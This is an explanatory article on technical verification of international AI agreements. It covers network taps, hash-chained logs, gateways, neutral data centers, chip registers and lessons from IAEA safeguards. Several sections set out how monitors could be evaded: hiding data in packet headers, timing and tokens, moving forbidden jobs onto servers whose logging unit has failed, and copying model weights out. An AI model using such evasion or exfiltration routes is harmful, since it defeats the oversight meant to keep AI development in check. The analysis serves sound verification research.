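The IAEA can leave a sealed camera alone for three months, but cameras, sensors or even guards would have to watch Cankaya's system constantly. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of his design, compares it with a US-Soviet missile treaty. For two decades, American inspectors stationed outside a Russian missile factory x-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked a plant in Utah.

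### Hidden messages in permitted traffic

Even if all traffic passes through the tap, an operator could hide the results of forbidden work in ordinary messages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Secure Gateway Device to make this harder. Software can put almost any number in some fields of a data packet's header, so an operator could encode a message in those numbers or in the time between packets. The gateway overwrites those fields with random numbers and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.

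A side that chose the random numbers alone could also use them to send messages, so the two sides choose them together. The operator's device picks a number *a* and the verifier's device picks *b*. Each commits to its number before seeing the other's, for example by sending a fingerprint of it. They then reveal both, and the gateway uses *a* XOR *b*, which combines the numbers bit by bit. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

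The largest remaining leak is in the AI's answers. A rerun may differ slightly from the original because chips round numbers differently, so the verifier has to tolerate small deviations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, which is a word or part of a word. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this gives

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

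At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave the building in a little over two days. This worst case assumes that the operator controls every answer the cluster produces. Faked hardware failures could carry only about a thousand bits a day.

Exact reruns would prevent most of the leakage. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* applies the same principle in a related design. The better a permitted computation predicts each token, the less data can be hidden in it. The design records fingerprints of encrypted traffic, and neither side has to trust the other's hardware.

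The gateway also cannot detect forbidden work whose results stay inside the data center. As an additional check, Cankaya suggests filling a machine's memory with random data and asking for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A machine can read its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds but needs one or two microseconds to fetch data from another machine. A slow answer would suggest that the operator was using the memory for something else. Cankaya knows of no experiment that has used this timing difference to distinguish two servers' memories over a network.

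### Readers' objections

Cankaya posted the draft on the forum LessWrong to invite criticism. One reader argued that exact reruns are unrealistic because a single unpredictable component in the software would prevent them. Cankaya replied that common inference programs already give identical results under fixed conditions, and that he had tested this himself. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the ones before it.

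False alarms are a more serious problem. For rules about what people use AI for, the design relies on "inspector agents", AI programs that read the sampled work and judge whether it is allowed. Readers commenting on Cankaya's draft predicted that these programs would often be wrong. A cheating operator could then keep its violations rare enough to pass as false alarms, until the verifier stopped taking alarms seriously.

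Suppose the program wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000. If the verifier checks 10,000 requests a day, it will get about ten false alarms. If the operator breaks the rules in 0.03 percent of requests, the same sample will contain about three real violations. The operator could call all thirteen alarms mistakes and be right about ten of them.

One critic complained that Cankaya had not answered this point. The draft does call for tests to find the typical causes of false alarms, and for an agreed investigation procedure that ends in a finding of either technical error or malice, but it does not specify the procedure. The objection is weaker for a rule such as a list of approved models, because a rerun can show fairly clearly which model produced an answer.

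Another reader asked whether the system would require a ban on training one model across several data centers, since data sent between them might also reach an unmonitored site. The reader suggested requiring the fingerprints leaving one center to match those arriving at the next. Cankaya called this a tricky case because the connections carry enormous amounts of data and are hard to secure. He thought very large clusters would probably make such training unnecessary. If states insisted on allowing it, the verifier could sample the connecting fibers at random, without the operator knowing which fiber or when. He also suggested starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for checking training were ready.

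The point about large clusters applies to honest developers, who can choose the most convenient site. A cheater might split its training across small sites because they attract less attention. Newer training methods let groups of machines work separately and exchange results only occasionally. *If you can't trust then verify* suggests that this might let a verifier rerun one group's share of the training without taking over the whole data center, provided that the rerun could match the original exactly.

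### A neutral data center for the checks

The Oxford-led *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving the checks out of the operator's building. The operator would send encrypted records to a second data center, preferably in a neutral country. Both sides would inspect that center before use and monitor it afterward.

The operator's own data center can produce the fingerprints in two ways. One uses confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that protects data while the chip processes it and attests to which program the chip is running. Current chip attestation has published weaknesses, and NVIDIA did not design the version on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

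The other way uses narrow-purpose hardware in the network, which keeps a full copy of the traffic for the operator and sends only fingerprints to the verifier. A device with a single job can use older, simpler chips, which the two sides can test or manufacture together. Harack and colleagues think that such devices might take as little as several months of focused work to develop. New functions inside AI chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design the chips and operators would then have to replace their old ones. If the sides could not agree on one trustworthy network device, each could install its own, and a third party could add another. Any difference between the devices' fingerprints would trigger an alarm.

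The operator gives the neutral center the original data in encrypted form, and the verifier supplies its tests. The fingerprints prove that nobody has changed the data. Both sides can review the code before it runs, but confidential computing keeps the operator's data and the sensitive parts of the verifier's tests hidden. The center releases only the results and then deletes the data. The verifier has good reason to keep some tests secret, because an operator who knew them could prepare a model to pass.

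If the automatic checks could not settle a dispute, human assessors might examine selected data and report one yes-or-no answer per judgment. Because an assessor's memory cannot be wiped like a computer's, the operator might demand restrictions on the assessor's later work. In the most extreme version, assessors would live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most cases.

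The proposal's physical measures borrow more directly from nuclear inspections. Inspectors would visit often while the equipment was being set up, then return for repairs, random checks and challenge inspections. The two sides would monitor the entrances and install cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and motion sensors to detect tampering without revealing the computations. A power meter that records totals over longer periods is much safer than one that takes readings 1,000 times a second, which can leak information about what a chip is processing.

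A neutral center puts the sensitive checks in one place, so the parties would not need a secure room in every data center, but the operator has to let encrypted secrets leave its building. Both sides might also want the right to wipe or destroy the center's memory in an emergency. Harack and colleagues know of no robust public solution to the security problems of such a center, and they consider its feasibility one of the main uncertainties in the field. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

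### Cameras on the chips and controls at the entrance

A log does not help if a state has data centers that the verifier does not know about. Another reader raised this with Cankaya, who agreed but left the problem outside his design. Scher and Thiergart (2024) begin *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* with this problem, asking how states could count AI chips and make sure the chips stay where they are.

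Each state would declare its data centers and register the chips in them. Inspectors would visit and check a random sample. If a state could move chips between visits, inspectors would install cameras aimed at the chips, and controls around the site would prevent smuggling. This arrangement is the closest match to containment and surveillance at a spent-fuel pond. The cameras would show that the chips were still in place but not what they were computing.

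Tracking new AI chips would be easier than finding those already in use, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Millions of chips were already in use by 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central system that had tracked them. A missing AI chip is hard to distinguish from other computer equipment at a distance.

They estimate how soon each method could be ready:

| Method | Estimate in 2024 |
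|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | High feasibility, less than one year |
| Inspections, with cameras if needed | Technically possible at once, but politically difficult |
| Secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure added to existing chips | One to two years to develop, then about a year to produce and install |
| New chips that can securely report their location | At least two years, then more than a year to replace most old chips |

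The fastest methods require the most access, which creates considerable political difficulty. Scher and Thiergart assume that an agreement would have strong political support and that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade it.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can apply "compute accounting", which resembles accounting for nuclear material. A data center with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 7 million of those hours, only 200,000 remain unexplained. That is too few for a forbidden training run that needs a million chip-hours. The run could still have been split across five or more such sites, so inspectors have to add up the unexplained hours across all of them.

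Another method would limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links with one another but an outside connection only fast enough for text. The group could answer users' requests but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. The verifier would need physical access and monitoring to make sure nobody added a faster cable, but would not need to see any code.

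### Six layers of verification

In 2025 Mauricio Baker and four co-authors combined several of these methods in a framework of six largely independent layers. The first uses the security features built into AI chips, the next two use separate monitoring devices, including network taps, and the last three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. The layering resembles the IAEA's dual systems on dry stores.

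Cankaya and colleagues use the same framework to define their gateway's purpose. It separates four questions: whether the operator's declaration is accurate, whether the declared work follows the rules, whether the known computers also did undeclared work, and whether the state has undeclared computers. The gateway mainly addresses the third and provides evidence on the first two. The fourth requires inspections, chip tracking and intelligence.

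Which layer to build first is open to debate. One reader of Cankaya's draft wanted to begin with cheap, coarse monitoring, using operating data that cloud companies already collect. Software would label each job as training, inference or "potentially training", and a "potentially training" label would prompt an inspection. This could start sooner than complete logging, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could disguise its work from such measurements. Harack and colleagues add that detailed power data cannot yet reliably identify a job even when nobody is trying to hide it.

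Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, and both he and Baker commented on Cankaya's draft. The proposals' agreement on network taps and physical inspection is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be.

### What exists so far

The complete systems exist only on paper, though researchers have built or tested some of the parts.

| Part | Built or tested | Still missing |
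|---|---|---|
| Gateway that fingerprints all traffic | Software simulation | Hardware demonstration |
| Removal of hidden messages from packet headers | Reprogrammed commercial switch | Simpler device with its functions fixed in hardware |
| Exact reruns of AI answers | Proof of concept with one small language model | Efficient version, and a method for training |
| Verified wiping of memory | Early experiments | Tests against a determined cheater |
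| AI program that acts as inspector | Demonstration that told training from inference | Resistance to deception and a low rate of false alarms |
| Neutral data center | Confidential computing on existing chips | A secure, jointly inspected facility |

The gateway simulation processed about 39 megabits per second. A single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues do not see this gap as a fundamental obstacle, because the reprogrammed switch has already handled packet headers at 100 gigabits per second. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the engineers' time.

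Amodo Design, an engineering company, is working on network taps and memory wiping. It is studying whether optical splitters will work on the fastest links inside data centers, since a splitter diverts some of the light and weakens the signal that reaches the receiver. If this causes too many errors, verifiers may have to rely on taps at the outer connections, which carry less traffic but also less evidence about training.

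Other practical questions are still open. Cankaya asks how the two sides could install the taps securely and supply them with power, and what kind of alarm could get past a hostile state if the devices disagreed. He and his colleagues also want outside specialists to attack the gateway design, as in the IAEA's vulnerability assessments.

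## Monitoring rules applied to a data-center log

A hypothetical data center has 1,000 servers, each holding eight AI chips. A logging unit on each server's network cable copies the data passing in and out and writes one 200-byte record every second. These numbers are illustrative. The arrangement follows an option in the six-layer framework in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025). The paper considers taps on every chip or one per server, and describes taps inside the chips' own connections as likely to be very difficult to add.

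Eight rules from nuclear monitoring apply to such a log, some more easily than others:

| Rule | In the data center |
|---|---|
| Sign each record where it is made. | Works unchanged |
| Enclose everything that carries unsigned data. | Needs a new device, and repairs disturb it |
| Keep a copy on site until the verifier has the data. | Works unchanged |
| Have each device report its own condition. | Works, but the operator can exploit failures |
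| Have the operator declare before it sees the verifier's data. | Works in a changed form |
| Let the verifier control software patches. | Works for the logging units, conflicts with server updates |
| Design the equipment in before construction. | Works for new sites only |
| Agree in advance what follows a gap. | Needs a new procedure |

### From the cable to the signature

The unit computes a fingerprint of each second's traffic, puts it in a record and signs the record with a private key that never leaves the housing. The signed record can then safely cross the operator's own network. Even a small processor can easily produce one signature a second.

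Two 32-byte fingerprints and a 64-byte signature leave 72 bytes for a counter, the time, the unit's identity and the amount of traffic. The time is in whole seconds, which the operator can check against its own clock. A dishonest verifier could hide stolen data in fractions of a second, a risk that led Cankaya to leave time stamps out of his design.

The enclosure has to cover the unit and the cable connecting it to the server. At half a meter of cable per server, 1,000 servers would need 500 meters of enclosed cable. If the units sat in a cabinet 20 meters away, they would need 20 kilometers.

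Even the short cables are too many to inspect by eye, since an inspector spending five minutes on each would need 83 hours. Checking 60 units at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding tampering if the operator had altered 50 of them, but only a 6 percent chance if it had altered one. The enclosures therefore have to detect intrusion themselves, as Tolk and colleagues recommend for nuclear plants. The IAEA is testing equipment for time-domain reflectometry, which sends a pulse along a cable and uses the echoes to find changes in it. A data center would need similar equipment small and cheap enough for every server.

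### Three records in a chain

Each record has a counter one higher than the last. It also contains the fingerprint of the previous record, which links the records into a hash chain. If *m*(*n*) is the content of record *n*, its fingerprint is

*h*(*n*) = H(*n*, *m*(*n*), *h*(*n* − 1))

where H is the method of computing fingerprints. The unit signs *h*(*n*). Here are three records with invented four-character fingerprints (real ones are much longer):

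| Counter | Time | Traffic | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 14:03:20 | 40 MB | 7c1e | a93f |
| 502 | 14:03:21 | 900 MB | a93f | 40d2 |
| 503 | 14:03:22 | 35 MB | 40d2 | e6b8 |

If the operator deletes record 502 to hide the burst of traffic logged there, the counter jumps from 501 to 503, and record 503 refers to a fingerprint, 40d2, that no remaining record has. Renumbering record 503 would change its fingerprint and invalidate its signature.

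If the operator instead changes 900 MB to 40 MB in record 502, the record's fingerprint no longer matches the one in record 503, and the signature on record 502 is no longer valid.

The signature alone would reveal this alteration as long as the key stays secret. The chain helps if someone later steals the key. An operator who extracted the key at 15:00 could sign a false record 502, but would also have to rewrite record 503 and every record after it. If the verifier had received the fingerprint e6b8 at 14:04, the rewritten chain would not match it.

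This protection depends on the verifier holding a recent fingerprint. *BioFirewall* (2026), a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, keeps its log in a hash chain and warns that anyone who controls both the log and the checking can rewrite the chain from any point. Deleting records from the end is even easier, because if the operator removes record 503 and all later ones, records 501 and 502 still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* can therefore check the log against the latest fingerprint and a record count, both stored elsewhere.

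An ordinary cloud audit log does not meet this condition. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes audit trails for AI agents, notes that Amazon's CloudTrail protects its logs with cryptographic hashes but still requires trust in Amazon as the operator. That trust is not available when the operator is a party to the dispute, as it would be in an inspected data center.

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes a further protection, a system that keeps changing its secret key so that someone who steals the current key cannot use it to forge earlier records. The system also prevents replay, in which an attacker passes off genuine old records as new. A logging unit's counter must keep its value through a power cut, because if it restarted at 1, the verifier might accept old records a second time.

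A chain of log records cannot show that an event is missing if the unit never recorded it. If traffic bypasses the unit on a second cable, every counter, fingerprint and signature in the log will still be correct. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a security design for AI-controlled robots, states that its own log has this limit and cannot guarantee that every event was recorded when it happened.

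A unit that loses power also writes nothing, but the verifier can detect the gap. Suppose the unit stops after record 503 and resumes an hour later with record 504. The record numbers are consecutive, but the timestamps jump from 14:03:22 to 15:03:22. Because the unit should write a record every second even when the server is idle, the verifier knows that 3,599 records are missing.

### Ninety days of records

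The log is small by the standards of a data center:

1,000 units × 200 bytes × 86,400 seconds = 17.28 gigabytes a day

Storing 90 days of the log, to match the usual time between visits to unattended nuclear instruments, takes about 1.6 terabytes for the whole site, or 1.6 gigabytes per unit, which fits on an ordinary memory card. The operator also has to keep the traffic itself for later checks, and that traffic takes far more space.

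Sending the records as they are made takes 1.6 megabits per second, less than the satellite link at Mochovce could carry in 2005. After a 90-day interruption, a 2-megabit link would have only 0.4 megabits per second to spare for the backlog and would need almost a year to clear it. A 1-gigabit link could clear it in about three and a half hours.

The agreement also has to cover what happens when the local store fills up. If the unit overwrites its oldest records, an operator can erase evidence by cutting the link and waiting 90 days. A safer design would keep every record until the verifier confirms receipt, and raise an alarm well before the unit runs out of space.

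Signatures may take up more room in future, since the smallest in ML-DSA, a US standard designed to resist quantum computers, are 2,420 bytes long. Putting one in every record would increase the log to about 221 gigabytes a day. The unit could instead sign once a minute, since the chain ties the records in between to the next signed fingerprint. The log would then be slightly smaller than the original, but a sudden failure could leave up to a minute of records unsigned.

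The verifier can check one record without going through a whole day's log. Software can combine the fingerprints in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint represents all 86.4 million records. Proving that one record belongs to this structure, called a Merkle tree, takes 27 other fingerprints. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* suggests having the taps sign the top of a similar structure, so that the operator cannot drop fingerprints on their way to the verifier.

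### A thousand units that almost always work

Suppose each unit works 99.9 percent of the time and fails independently of the others. The chance that all of them are working at a given moment is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

| Units down at the same moment | Share of the time |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One | 37% |
| Two | 18% |
| Three | 6% |
| Four or more | 2% |

On average one unit is down at any moment, so the site loses a total of 24 hours of records a day. (The IAEA's own 99.9 percent figure does not measure working time.) Operators of large AI clusters are used to small failure rates producing frequent failures. *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (Hoffman and Smith, 2026), by two NVIDIA engineers, calls a 0.01 percent failure rate "a daily guarantee" at more than 10,000 chips.

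The units can report the status of their power, temperature, clock and tamper sensors, much as IAEA cameras and seals do. The IAEA uses its remote links to take inventory of equipment in the field, and in the same way a verifier could check every day that all 1,000 units respond.

But the operator can exploit the same failures, as Tolk and Zendel warn. Encrypting the health reports does not help much, because the operator carries the data and can see when a unit stops sending it. With one unit down on average, the operator would often have an unmonitored server available and could move a forbidden job there within minutes.

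The 24 lost server-hours amount to 192 chip-hours a day, or 0.1 percent of the site's capacity. A forbidden training run that needed a million chip-hours would take 14 years at that rate. The loss matters more if the chips are used to answer requests. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip, the rate Cankaya and colleagues use, the unmonitored chips could produce about 1.4 billion tokens a day.

The agreement could require a server to stop whenever its logging unit fails. This would cause little disruption to work that easily moves to another server, but it would severely disrupt large training runs, in which thousands of chips work in step. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), an account of Google's repair system, explains that one failed machine often halts the whole job. A run using all 1,000 servers could proceed only 37 percent of the time.

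A second unit on each server would largely solve this. Both units on a given server would be down only one millionth of the time, so 99.9 percent of the time every server would have at least one working unit. This again assumes that units fail independently. A shared power supply or a faulty patch could disable both at once, so the two units should have separate batteries and preferably come from different manufacturers.

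### Declaring before the sample is drawn

In a nuclear plant, an operator who sees the verifier's reading first can adjust its declaration to exploit measurement error. A fingerprint of network traffic has no measurement error, and the operator already has the traffic. Cankaya can therefore let the operator see the fingerprints before it writes the manifest that serves as its declaration.

The operator must not know in advance which records the verifier will check. According to Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 random checks will detect false entries with 96 percent confidence if 0.1 percent of all entries are false. In the imaginary data center, that would be 86,400 false entries a day. An operator who saw the list of checks first could make those 3,200 entries truthful, leave the rest false and pass every time.

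The agreement should therefore set a deadline for the manifest, such as noon the next day, and have the verifier draw the sample only afterward. The original form of the rule still applies to any instrument with measurement error. If the verifier also has a power meter, for example, the operator should declare its power use before seeing the reading.

### Software updates

Controlling patches suits the logging units because they do one job and may go years without a change. When a unit needs a patch, it should record the fingerprints of the old and new software in its log. The verifier could update one unit on each server first and leave the other running until it knew the patch worked.

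Urgent patches are harder to handle. Haddal and colleagues recommend a new vulnerability assessment after every modification, but a unit with a known security hole would then have to run unpatched or stop during the assessment. One compromise is to let the verifier install an urgent patch immediately and rely more on the second unit's records until the assessment is complete.

The same control over the servers would conflict with how operators maintain them. Operators continuously update operating systems and firmware, the low-level software built into hardware, to fix bugs and vulnerabilities (Ding, Gao and colleagues 2026, *Cost-Aware Duration Prediction for Software Upgrades in Datacenters*). Meta (2024) reported updating more than 50 components on its AI training clusters and carrying out thousands of disruptive tasks on AI servers every day. If the verifier had to approve each update,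 servers would run for weeks with known security holes.

Advance notice would be more practical than approval. The operator would register the fingerprint of each new version before installing it, and every server would attest at startup to the versions it was running. The verifier would then know exactly which software to examine if suspicions arose later, though neither step would show that a new version was harmless.

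The check has to allow for servers in one cluster briefly running different versions of the lower-level software, because Meta introduces changes gradually. If 50 components each had an old and a new version in use, a server could have any of 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. That would make a single fingerprint of all the software useless for checking, but the verifier could easily check each component against a list of 100 permitted versions.

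Updates also interrupt work. Meta aims to update its whole fleet in 45 days for a new operating system and 90 days for new firmware, according to *PIMS* (Leonhardi, Kalyvianaki and colleagues, 2026). At that pace, the imaginary data center would update the operating system on about 22 servers a day and the firmware on about 11. Most such maintenance requires a reboot, according to *Keeping a Hypervisor Fleet Up to Date with Minimal Customer Disruption* (Kutlay, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the cloud company Akamai.

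If the AI servers kept the log themselves, these updates alone could interrupt it more than 30 times a day. A separate logging unit with its own power can keep recording that a server is silent, and the verifier can compare the silent periods with the operator's declared maintenance schedule. Meta's scheduling program, OpsPlanner, already handles a million operations a day, so a large operator could probably produce these declarations automatically.

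### Repairs and replacement parts

Nuclear instruments may stay sealed for months, but technicians have to work on AI servers every day. Wen and colleagues put the average time between failures in a cluster of 100,000 chips at 15 to 18 minutes, which would mean six to eight failures a day for 8,000 chips. Cankaya and colleagues estimate one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, based on a training run at Meta, which would mean about four a day for 8,000 chips.

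A server can have more than 100 replaceable parts. At Google, software identifies the part most likely to be faulty, and a technician reconnects or replaces it. The server then goes through hours of tests, and if it fails them, the process starts again. Any of these steps could disturb the sealed cable to the logging unit.

The IAEA requires an inspector to be present whenever an operator opens shared equipment. In a data center, this rule would require inspectors to be on site day and night. A better model is the electronic seal that plant staff can open and close themselves while a camera records them. The seal would have to be small enough for a server's network port.

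The operator could disguise forbidden work as these tests, because the tests run the chips hard without serving any customer. If four to eight servers a day each spent ten hours in repair, that would be 320 to 640 chip-hours, more than the 192 lost to failed logging units. The operator should therefore declare its test programs like any other work and keep servers under repair connected through their logging units.

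Parts also enter and leave the building. Scher and Thiergart think that joint monitoring of the entrances could be ready in less than two years, and that existing fences and cameras would probably be enough. The verifier would also have to test discarded chips or watch their destruction, because a chip the operator has written off as broken might still work at an undeclared site.

Some servers have to go back to the manufacturer. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a study of recovery from hardware failures, reports that IBM experienced failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month and that many repairs required the vendor. Haddal and colleagues advise against returning safeguards devices to vendors, because someone could modify them there. The logging unit should therefore be a separate module that stays in the data center under seal when the server leaves.

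Routine maintenance can make inspection easier, though. Meta takes servers out of service in small groups and applies all the waiting upgrades together. An inspector could check the seals while the servers are out of service. Checking 22 servers a day, at five minutes each, would take less than two hours a day and cover the whole site in about 45 days.

### Building it in or adding it later

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the think tank IAPS, reports that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start and that some are impossible to add later. A new data center could be designed with short cable routes, space and backup power for two logging units per server, and a single monitored entrance for parts. Most of these features would cost little at the design stage, so including them would waste little money if no agreement ever required the units.

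Existing sites would need retrofitting, and their owners are unlikely to rebuild them. Cankaya wants a system that operators can install within weeks or months for less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. For a $300,000 server, the 1 percent limit allows $3,000 for two logging units, their seals and a share of the cameras. That may be feasible for simple devices, since the parts for Sandia's EDAS junction box cost about $370, but it leaves little for inspectors' wages. Installing the units during planned maintenance would avoid extra downtime.

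### What follows a gap

Cankaya warns that a technical fault, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, can look the same as an attempt to cheat. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, but excusing every fault makes cheating safe. He illustrates the danger of escalating over ambiguous evidence with the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons.

With one unit per server, the verifier would have to judge gaps statistically. If each gap lasted ten minutes, the 24 hours lost each day would consist of about 144 gaps. The number would vary by chance, typically by about 12, so the parties might set a limit of 180 to make false alarms rare. An operator could then add 36 gaps on an average day without exceeding the limit, which would hide 48 chip-hours of work. The verifier should also look at where the gaps occur, since accidental failures are unlikely to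 keep coinciding with a particular customer's jobs.

With two units per server, both would fail together only about once every three or four days, under the same assumptions. The verifier could then investigate each of these double gaps individually. An agreed procedure might look like this:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One unit fails and the other has a complete record | Replace the failed unit within a week |
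| Both units are down for a few minutes, and their health data suggest a fault | Operator explains the gap within a day, and the verifier checks extra samples from before and after it |
| Both units are down for more than an hour, or double gaps recur at one server | Server stops until an inspector has visited |
| A tamper sensor triggers, or the operator cannot produce a record whose fingerprint the verifier holds | Server stops and a formal investigation begins |

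The time limits are only examples, but the parties need to agree on limits before the first gap occurs, because afterward each side would know which limits favored it.

Tolk and colleagues also require every safeguards system to have a plan for restoring trust after a suspected compromise. In the data center, the verifier would remove the suspect unit for examination and install a sealed spare with a new key. The first record of the new chain would contain the last fingerprint received from the old unit, so the log would show where the break occurred. If the examination showed that someone had extracted the old key, the verifier would need other evidence for every record whose fingerprint it had not received before the theft.

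## Where AI workloads differ from nuclear material

Most of the nuclear rules carry over to the hypothetical data center because they concern the handling of records, and a signed record needs much the same care whether it comes from a spent-fuel pond or a network cable. But a log of computing may not support the same conclusions as a log of fuel movements. Fuel stays in place until someone moves it, while a computation ends when the chips finish it and leaves only what someone saved.

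### Published views of the comparison

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 IAEA verification tools, looks for an AI counterpart to each, and assesses whether and how soon that counterpart would be technically, institutionally and politically feasible. It takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

The published table rates three of the 24. A public database of news, research and company announcements, modeled on one the IAEA keeps, gets a high rating because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating because AI companies already publish "system cards" on their models' abilities and risks but would have to be willing to go further. A compulsory list of all the hardware in a data center gets a low rating.

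The table has no entry for cameras, seals or unattended monitoring, so it does not show how feasible Krawec considers them. But the hardware list scores low because no central body exists that could demand it, and cameras and seals would face the same obstacle.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. Baker, who later led the work on the six-layer framework, reviewed nonproliferation treaties, US-Russian weapons limits, and nuclear test bans. The strongest verification system in each category had no known major failure, but some weaker predecessors failed. Under the original comprehensive safeguards agreements, inspectors concentrated on declared plants, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon in buildings next to the ones they visited. The program's discovery after the 1991 Gulf War led to the additional protocol.

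Baker then argues that the main objections states raised to nuclear inspections, such as cost and the exposure of secrets, would be no harder to overcome for AI, provided that states prepare. They would need secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing the work on them, and they should start with a limited system that is easy to extend. Baker considers only training that uses very large numbers of specialized chips, and assumes that the chips contain a mechanism for checking them, such as a tamper-evident log of their activity.

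A lot depends on that assumption. Baker concedes that nuclear arms control "offers no obvious analogues to software or hardware-centered verification". Three years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still classed meters inside chips as a research project and estimated that the most important mechanisms of this kind would take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy widely. Baker makes a good case that the politics could be manageable if the technology works, but doesn't settle whether it will work.

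In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, published in Lawfare, Wasil (2024) doubts that good information is enough to ensure compliance. The IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons, the OPCW, can establish facts but rely on governments for most enforcement. When the OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger measures in the UN Security Council. Wasil expects compliance with an AI agreement to vary with politics too, but thinks that even a temporary agreement could buy time for safety research. Iran's conduct since 2021 fits this account. However, the warning applies to agreements in general and is not a reason to expect monitoring to work worse in data centers than in nuclear plants.

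*Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* (Brundage, 2025), written during the June 2025 attacks on Iran, makes a similar point about enforcement. Brundage still considers the supply of AI chips much easier to monitor than nuclear technology, because there is only one TSMC (the leading chip manufacturer) and one ASML (which makes essential chipmaking machines), but nine nuclear powers. The comparison is uneven because it compares suppliers with nuclear-armed states, but Baker also finds the chip supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one.

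### A copied model leaves nothing missing

Nuclear accounting works because a kilogram of plutonium cannot be in two places at once. If someone takes 8 kilograms from a store, the next weighing comes out 8 kilograms short. An inventory of AI models would not reveal that someone had stolen a model by copying it, because the original file would still be complete.

A copy is also easy to move. A one-terabyte model can pass through a single 100-gigabit link in 80 seconds, or someone can carry it out of the building on a pocket-sized drive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research suggesting that the size of the largest models may make unauthorized copying somewhat easier to detect, but this helps only if the verifier monitors every exit. Once a copy is outside, its holder can make more. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that releasing a trained model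 has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls that depend on hardware.

AI workloads also leave less physical evidence. Inspectors found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared, but Baker knows of no obvious AI equivalent to that kind of sampling. This makes a gap in the record more serious. Inspectors can recount spent fuel after a camera at the pond fails, but recounting chips after a logging unit fails will not show what the chips did in the meantime. The closest nuclear parallel is Iran's centrifuge production, where the IAEA could not reconstruct the missing months from a later count.

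The usual reply is to monitor the chips, because nobody can copy a chip and each one can do only a limited amount of work per hour. Baker, like Scher and Thiergart, proposes that states register their chips and inspectors check a random sample. Baker's system would also monitor factories, shipments and the destruction of old chips. By Baker's count, the system would have at least five layers of defense against secret chip stocks and three against tampering with declared chips.

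Baker also estimates how many chips inspectors would have to examine. If *M* of the world's *N* chips are in violation, a 90 percent chance of detection requires this many random checks:

*n* ≈ 2.3 × *N*/*M*

Baker assumes 2.5 billion chips, deliberately far more than existed, and a violation that needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would then have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year. Baker puts the IAEA's annual workload at about 25,000 seals and 140,000 other items. If there were 25 million chips, inspectors would have to examine about 580 to 5,800 a year.

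The result depends on how long cheaters are assumed to need the chips. If they needed them for only a month, inspectors would have to repeat the whole sample every month, or up to 7 million checks a year in Baker's large case. Chip counts also measure capacity, not use, so the verifier still needs some record of what the chips did.

### From a simple fact to a judgment

The camera above a spent fuel pond has to show whether a cask moved, and the enrichment monitor in Iran had to show whether enrichment stayed below 3.67 percent. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts such measurements with an AI data center, where inspectors would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computations.

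An accurate log may therefore still leave room for dispute. Suppose an agreement requires developers to declare any training run above 10²⁴ operations. A company trains a model with 6 × 10²³ operations, saves it, and a month later continues from the saved version with another 6 × 10²³. The log could record all of this correctly, but the parties would still have to decide whether it was one run above the threshold or two below it.

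*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists several other ways around such a limit. A developer can train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use it to produce a smaller model that stays below the limit. The developer can also enlarge a model after the first round of training, or get better answers from a finished model by giving it more computing time. Another way is to split the work among several cloud companies. Training the language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, and a run of that size could in theory appear as 58 separate jobs of 10²² each.

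The US National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states could count and cap. In its view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over inputs such as computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a good argument against a treaty limiting the number of AI systems, but a weaker one against monitoring chips and chip factories, which are inputs that inspectors can count.

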